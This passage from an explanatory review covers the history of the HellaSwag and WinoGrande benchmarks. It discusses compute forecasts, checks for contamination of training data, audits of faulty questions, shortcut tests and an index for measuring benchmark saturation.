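| T5-11B, the basis of UNICORN | Fine-tuning | 3.3 × 10²² | 93.9% |
| GPT-3 | Prompting | 3.1 × 10²³ | 79.3% |
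| GPT-4 | Prompting | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The 2019 forecast | Fine-tuning | About 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 95.6% |

UNICORN came within two points of the human score with about 1,500 times less pre-training computation than the forecast for matching it. RoBERTa had already broken the trend much earlier. A straight line from BERT-Large's score to the human score at the forecast amount of computation rises by just under ten points for every tenfold increase. RoBERTa used eight times as much computation as BERT-Large, which on that line predicts a gain of about nine points, but it gained 38. Its better pre-training was the kind of improvement that the forecast left out.

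### Forecasts made from GPT-3

GPT-3 gave forecasters better data because OpenAI had trained and tested eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated the results by eye to larger parameter counts. HellaSwag scores seemed to be leveling off, suggesting that larger models would not do very well on it, and the trend for WinoGrande was unclear. GPT-4 later nearly matched people on HellaSwag but fell short of them on WinoGrande.

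Finnveden's analysis helps to explain the mistake. OpenAI trained all eight versions on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so plotting scores against size understates how much a larger model can gain. Finnveden instead plotted scores against each version's average error in predicting the next token, then used published scaling laws, which relate that error to a model's size, data and computation, to estimate what a given score would cost. Finnveden fitted straight lines, and also S-shaped curves in the expectation that progress would slow near the top.

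This forecast covered eleven groups of benchmarks, with HellaSwag in the group on completing texts and WinoGrande in the group on Winograd problems. Finnveden expected near-perfect scores across the groups to take at least a thousand times more computation, and thought them more likely than not after an increase of 100,000 to a million times. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag with only about 64 times as much computation as GPT-3, by Epoch's estimate. That result doesn't refute the forecast, which was about the whole collection, including tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words.

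In April 2022, Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared PaLM with the curves drawn from GPT-3. PaLM scored below them on both the completion group and the Winograd group, despite two years of progress in methods. By May 2023, Finnveden had switched to newer scaling laws and redrawn the curves with PaLM included. GPT-4 scored close to the new curve for HellaSwag but below the one for WinoGrande. The HellaSwag match is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, because the new curve used later data. But the WinoGrande shortfall appeared both times, which suggests that more computation helps prompted models less on that test.

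### Had the models seen the answers?

Prompted models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include benchmark questions or their source texts. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to remove every passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark question, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug left such passages in some long documents, and retraining would have cost too much, so the team counted the remaining overlaps and scored the affected questions separately.

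A search for overlaps with GPT-3's training data found 152 among HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions and none in WinoGrande. GPT-3 scored 86.2% on the overlapping HellaSwag questions and 79.2% on the rest, so the overlaps changed its overall score by only 0.1 points. The search can miss passages with slightly different wording, but its results give no sign that GPT-3's scores depended on leaked questions.

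The evidence on GPT-4 is more limited. OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each of 1,000 WinoGrande questions and flagged about 0.9% of the questions. It did not check the HellaSwag test set. OpenAI argued that the set had been held back and that GPT-4 scored almost the same, 95.6%, on the validation questions, which it had excluded from the training data.

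Withholding the answers prevents a model from learning them from a copy of the test, but the model can still be trained on the texts that the questions came from. The right ending of a WikiHow question is the next passage of a public article, so training on the article includes the opening followed by that ending. The captions also came from a published dataset. As with RoBERTa, GPT-4's higher score on WikiHow could come from training on the articles or from the longer endings.

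The validation score would answer this objection if OpenAI had removed the matching passages of the articles from the training data as well as the benchmark's own files, because GPT-4 would then have done just as well without having read the source texts. OpenAI does not say whether it removed the passages too, and it has published nothing about how it assembled the training data.

The answers to PIQA, a benchmark of practical physical knowledge, were also secret, but Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's training data contained some of the web pages the benchmark's writers had used. They flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the remaining ones than on the full set. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop. The team therefore suspected that GPT-3 did better on the flagged questions because they were easier, rather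 than because it had memorized the answers, though they could not prove this.

WinoGrande is less exposed to this problem. Crowd workers made up its sentences, so no original text online contains the answers. A model's pretraining data could still include the benchmark's training and validation questions, whose answers are public.

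## Audits, retirement and what is known of benchmark lifetimes, 2021 to 2026

Once models had matched people on HellaSwag and passed them on WinoGrande, researchers examined the questions more closely and found that many HellaSwag questions contain errors, that models can often pick the right ending without reading the opening, and that scores on both tests fall when they rework the questions. By then most developers of leading models had little use for either test, though both still help to compare small models.

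### Errors in HellaSwag

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. They gave it each question, the intended answer and a list of faults to look for. It flagged these shares of the questions:

| Fault | All questions | Captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language error in the opening | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
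| Language error in the right ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Language error in a wrong ending | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| A wrong ending that is nonsense in itself | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| A right ending that doesn't follow from the opening | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| More than one ending that fits equally well | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| A better ending than the intended one | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

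In one wrong ending, a car seat's color will improve "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which anyone can rule out without reading what came before it. Other questions have more than one plausible ending. In one about removing roof shingles, a man is sitting on a roof, and in the four endings he wraps a pair of skis, rips off tiles, holds a Rubik's cube or starts to pull up roofing. The last is the intended answer, but ripping off tiles fits about as well.

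The percentages for language errors are more reliable than those for nonsensical wrong endings. Two people also checked 100 of the questions. On language errors, Gemini agreed with each of them on 69% to 82% of questions, about as often as they agreed with each other. On nonsensical wrong endings, it agreed with one person on 79% of questions and the other on 47%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 40%. The 85.1% figure therefore depends heavily on what counts as nonsense. A smaller 2023 audit by Edwin Chen, which used a shorter list of faults, found errors in 36% of 300 questions.

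Errors in HellaSwag can make a question harder or easier, depending on whether they are in the right ending or a wrong one. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 62% overall, 38% on questions where the right ending was incoherent, and 65% on questions where a wrong ending had language errors. Removing the faulty questions would not give a good test, because it would remove most of the video captions and leave mainly how-to articles.

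### Answering without the opening

Chizhov and colleagues also deleted the opening of every question and had ten models choose among the endings alone. For all but one of the results below, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the endings. For the other result, the model saw all four endings and chose one by number.

| Model | Full question | Endings only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% |
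| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a number | 92% | 70% |

All ten models chose the correct ending without seeing the opening on 18% of the questions. Ten independent guessers, each with a 25% chance of being right, would all be right on about one question in a million, so the endings alone reveal a good deal about which one is correct.

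On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the opening. The team concluded that the opening is not decisive in about 68% of the questions, but the result does not establish this, because a model can make the same choice twice when the opening and the endings both point to it. The opening also helped where the endings were not enough. When Qwen 2.5 32B answered by number, its error rate fell from 30% without the opening to 8% with it.

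Memorized answers are unlikely to be the main cause of this pattern, although they could also produce it. The models often repeated wrong choices as well as right ones, and they were no more likely to repeat a choice on questions that closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set.

The length of the endings also affects scores. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't, even though the scoring method corrects for length.

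### Changing the questions

If a model knows what usually happens when someone picks up a barbell, it should be able to use that knowledge in more than one kind of question. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, tested this with 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. One of them describes a woman who walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it. In the right ending, she stands and lifts it over her head. The team made seven variants of each question:

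- Describe the same scene in different words.
- Give the ending and ask which opening led to it.
- Ask why she lifts the barbell.
- Put the sentences in the right order.
- Change the scene so that another ending becomes right, for example by having her decide not to lift.
- Ask what she will not do.
- Change the scene so that none of the endings fits, and add "none" as an option.

Alibaba's language model Qwen-Max drafted about 24,000 variants, and people checked them and kept 11,200. On the English questions, Qwen-Max scored 87.6% on the originals and an average of 62.6% on the variants. People scored about 96% on both.

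Rewording the scene caused little trouble for the 41 models that Li and colleagues tested, which counts against the idea that the models had merely memorized the wording. But asking what would not happen reduced average accuracy to 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models evidently tended to choose the ending that would be right without the "not".

Part of this failure may come from the scoring. For downloadable models, the team's basic method compared the probabilities of the endings. The barbell question asks what the woman will not do, and the right answer is that she "swings and lands in her arms". That phrase is improbable after almost any opening, so a model could understand the "not" and still give it a low probability. Several other variants, such as putting sentences in order, are also different tasks from the original. The lower scores show that models could not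 use their knowledge as flexibly as people, but they don't measure how much of the original 87.6% came from shortcuts.

*WinoWhat* tested WinoGrande by moving the blank to the end of each sentence. The pizza example could become "The pizza was warmer than the hot dog, and the one that was in the oven longer was the ___." Five language models proposed new versions of the 1,267 validation questions. The researchers chose the best ones, corrected 433 by hand and removed 82 questions that they considered faulty. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new versions:

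| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |

The researchers found little sign that memorization explained the drop. Pythia 12B's score fell from 63% to 52%, although none of the original questions appear in its pre-training text. Llama 2 70B's score also fell, from 79% to 70%, on 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public.

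However, the experiment changed the scoring along with the wording. With the blank at the end, there are few or no words after it to score in the usual way, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options themselves. A model may then favor "pizza" because it is the more likely word in general. *WinoWhat* suggests that the new scoring measures the skill better, but that is hard to tell without a version that changes only the wording or only the scoring. The paraphrases were also imperfect, with all three annotators accepting only 85 in a sample of 100.

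### Everyday inference or spotting machine-written text

The high HellaSwag scores could mean that models got better at judging what happens next, or that they got better at spotting the mistakes of a 2018 language model. Results from tests that left out the opening strongly favor the second explanation for part of the score. Given only the endings, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 64% of the way from chance to the human baseline.

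The rest of its score came from reading the opening, which is closer to what the test was meant to measure. Chizhov and colleagues found that removing the opening lowered models' scores more on the video captions than on WikiHow. The captions, where GPT-4 still trailed people, are therefore probably the better test of inference.

Scores also rose on WinoGrande, which has no machine-written text for models to detect, and this is separate evidence of real gains. Google's Gemma 3 12B fell to chance when Chizhov and colleagues removed the sentence from WinoGrande questions, leaving only the two answer options. This is limited evidence against shortcuts, because two bare nouns contain almost no information. Patterns within the sentence, such as the positive and negative wording that AFLite looked for, could still help a model.

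Both explanations are probably true of HellaSwag, in proportions that vary between models. A score of 95% is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of common sense, even though weaker models could not reach it.

### Retirement and remaining uses

Zellers and colleagues closed HellaSwag's leaderboard to new entries in November 2024, adding that most people had always used the validation set anyway. The hidden test answers had therefore protected few of the scores that developers published. HellaSwag and WinoGrande were both part of the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models. Hugging Face has since archived that version.

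Developers of downloadable models kept using HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues list Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 among the models whose reports include it, the last two from 2025. They think HellaSwag can still be a useful engineering signal alongside other tests, but shouldn't be used to decide which model is best.

A test that is too easy for the best models can still be the right difficulty for small ones. The eight models in the study with one to two billion parameters scored between 41% and 69% on HellaSwag. With 10,042 questions, each score has a margin of error of only about one percentage point, so most of the gaps between these models are real. Developers can also use HellaSwag on partly trained models that cannot yet follow instructions, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the endings. Such a model may give the correct ending the highest probability even if it cannot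 write its answer in the required format.

WinoGrande is less useful for this. Pythia's score rises only from 54% to 63% between its 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions. With 1,267 questions, each score is uncertain by almost three points, so the versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which scored 60% and 61%, are too close to tell apart.

Even for small models, a higher HellaSwag score doesn't always mean better reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to work through problems step by step, scored 42%, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 66%.

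### What counts as saturation

People use "saturated" to mean at least three things, and the two tests reached them at different times, if at all.

ST-MoE-32B passed the human score on WinoGrande in February 2022. On HellaSwag, models matched people in March 2021 if one allows for the margin of error in the human score, or in March 2023 if one counts GPT-4 as the first match.

Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. If the intended answer is wrong on 1.1% of HellaSwag questions, a model that always chose the best ending would score about 99%. If it also had to guess between two equally good endings on another 8%, it would score about 95%. GPT-4's 95.3% falls within this range, so it may have had little room left to improve. The estimate is rough, because Chizhov and colleagues considered the judgments about equally good endings too subjective for further analysis. WinoGrande's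 maximum score is also uncertain. *WinoWhat* removed 82 questions, or 6.5% of the validation set, but some had only grammatical errors and may still have a clear answer.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call it stagnation, which better models may end. Matching human scores isn't part of the definition, because a benchmark can still separate models that all score higher than people.

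Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated random error in the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap relative to that error. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap widens. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

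The best score on the leaderboard of Zellers and colleagues is 95.3%, and the fifth best is 82.2%. The test has about 10,000 questions, so √n is 100. SE comes to 0.044 and R to 3.0, which gives an index of about 0.0001. HellaSwag is hardly saturated by this measure because few strong models entered the leaderboard, and four of its top five scores date from 2019 and 2020.

A comparison of the best published scores gives a very different answer. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 96.1%, GPT-4 95.3% and UNICORN 93.9%. With the third score in place of the fifth, the index is 0.60, or moderate saturation. The same formula can be applied to other groups of scores:

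| Scores compared | Highest | Lowest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five on the HellaSwag leaderboard | 95.3% | 82.2% | 0.0001 |
| Three of the best published HellaSwag scores | 96.1% | 93.9% | 0.60 |
| Top five small models on HellaSwag | 69% | 59% | 0.11 |
| ST-MoE-32B, UNICORN, Zhang and colleagues' model, UnifiedQA and GPT-4 on WinoGrande | 96.1% | 87.5% | 0.17 |

These figures are only illustrations, since some rows mix validation and test scores or fine-tuned and prompted models.

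They also depend heavily on the square root of n in the first formula, where ordinary statistics would use n itself. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that the number of questions doesn't dominate the result, which means treating HellaSwag's 10,000 questions as if there were only 100. Dividing by n would lower the index for the three best HellaSwag scores from 0.60 to practically zero, because a gap of 2.2 points on 10,000 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

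Some discount is reasonable, because chance isn't the only source of error. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% or 92% on HellaSwag depending on how the researchers asked for its answer. But the formula doesn't use such differences to set the size of the discount, and a modest change in the discount could move a benchmark from one category to another.

The index also has no term for how close scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Under the paper's definitions, that is closer to stagnation than saturation.

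### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They drew most of the benchmarks from major developers' reports between 2022 and 2025. They found high or very high saturation in 29 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age is also an imperfect measure of how long a benchmark lasts, because the study compared tests of different ages at one point in time and didn't follow each one until its scores converged. HellaSwag would count as an old benchmark whether its useful life ended in 2021 or 2023.

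Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap between scores more weight when there are more questions. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers.

The study detected no difference from keeping test answers private, but only a handful of its benchmarks did so, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A private test set can also have little effect because developers don't use it, as with HellaSwag, where most reported scores on the public questions.

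The paper suggests that expert writing and adversarial design may delay saturation. Its examples include ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that remains unsaturated after years of use. HellaSwag and WinoGrande only weakly support the suggestion about adversarial design. Their makers filtered the questions against the best models they had, and both tests outlasted SWAG, which was filtered against much weaker models. But RoBERTa covered 85% of HellaSwag's range within about two months, and ST-MoE-32B outscored people on WinoGrande two years and seven months after its first version appeared.

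Both teams ran their filters before publication and then left the questions unchanged. The paper has a stronger argument for tests that keep adding questions as models improve, because developers can't keep optimizing for the same set. But this approach has limits, since LiveCodeBench, a programming test that also adds new questions, has an index of 0.77, and LiveBench's is higher.
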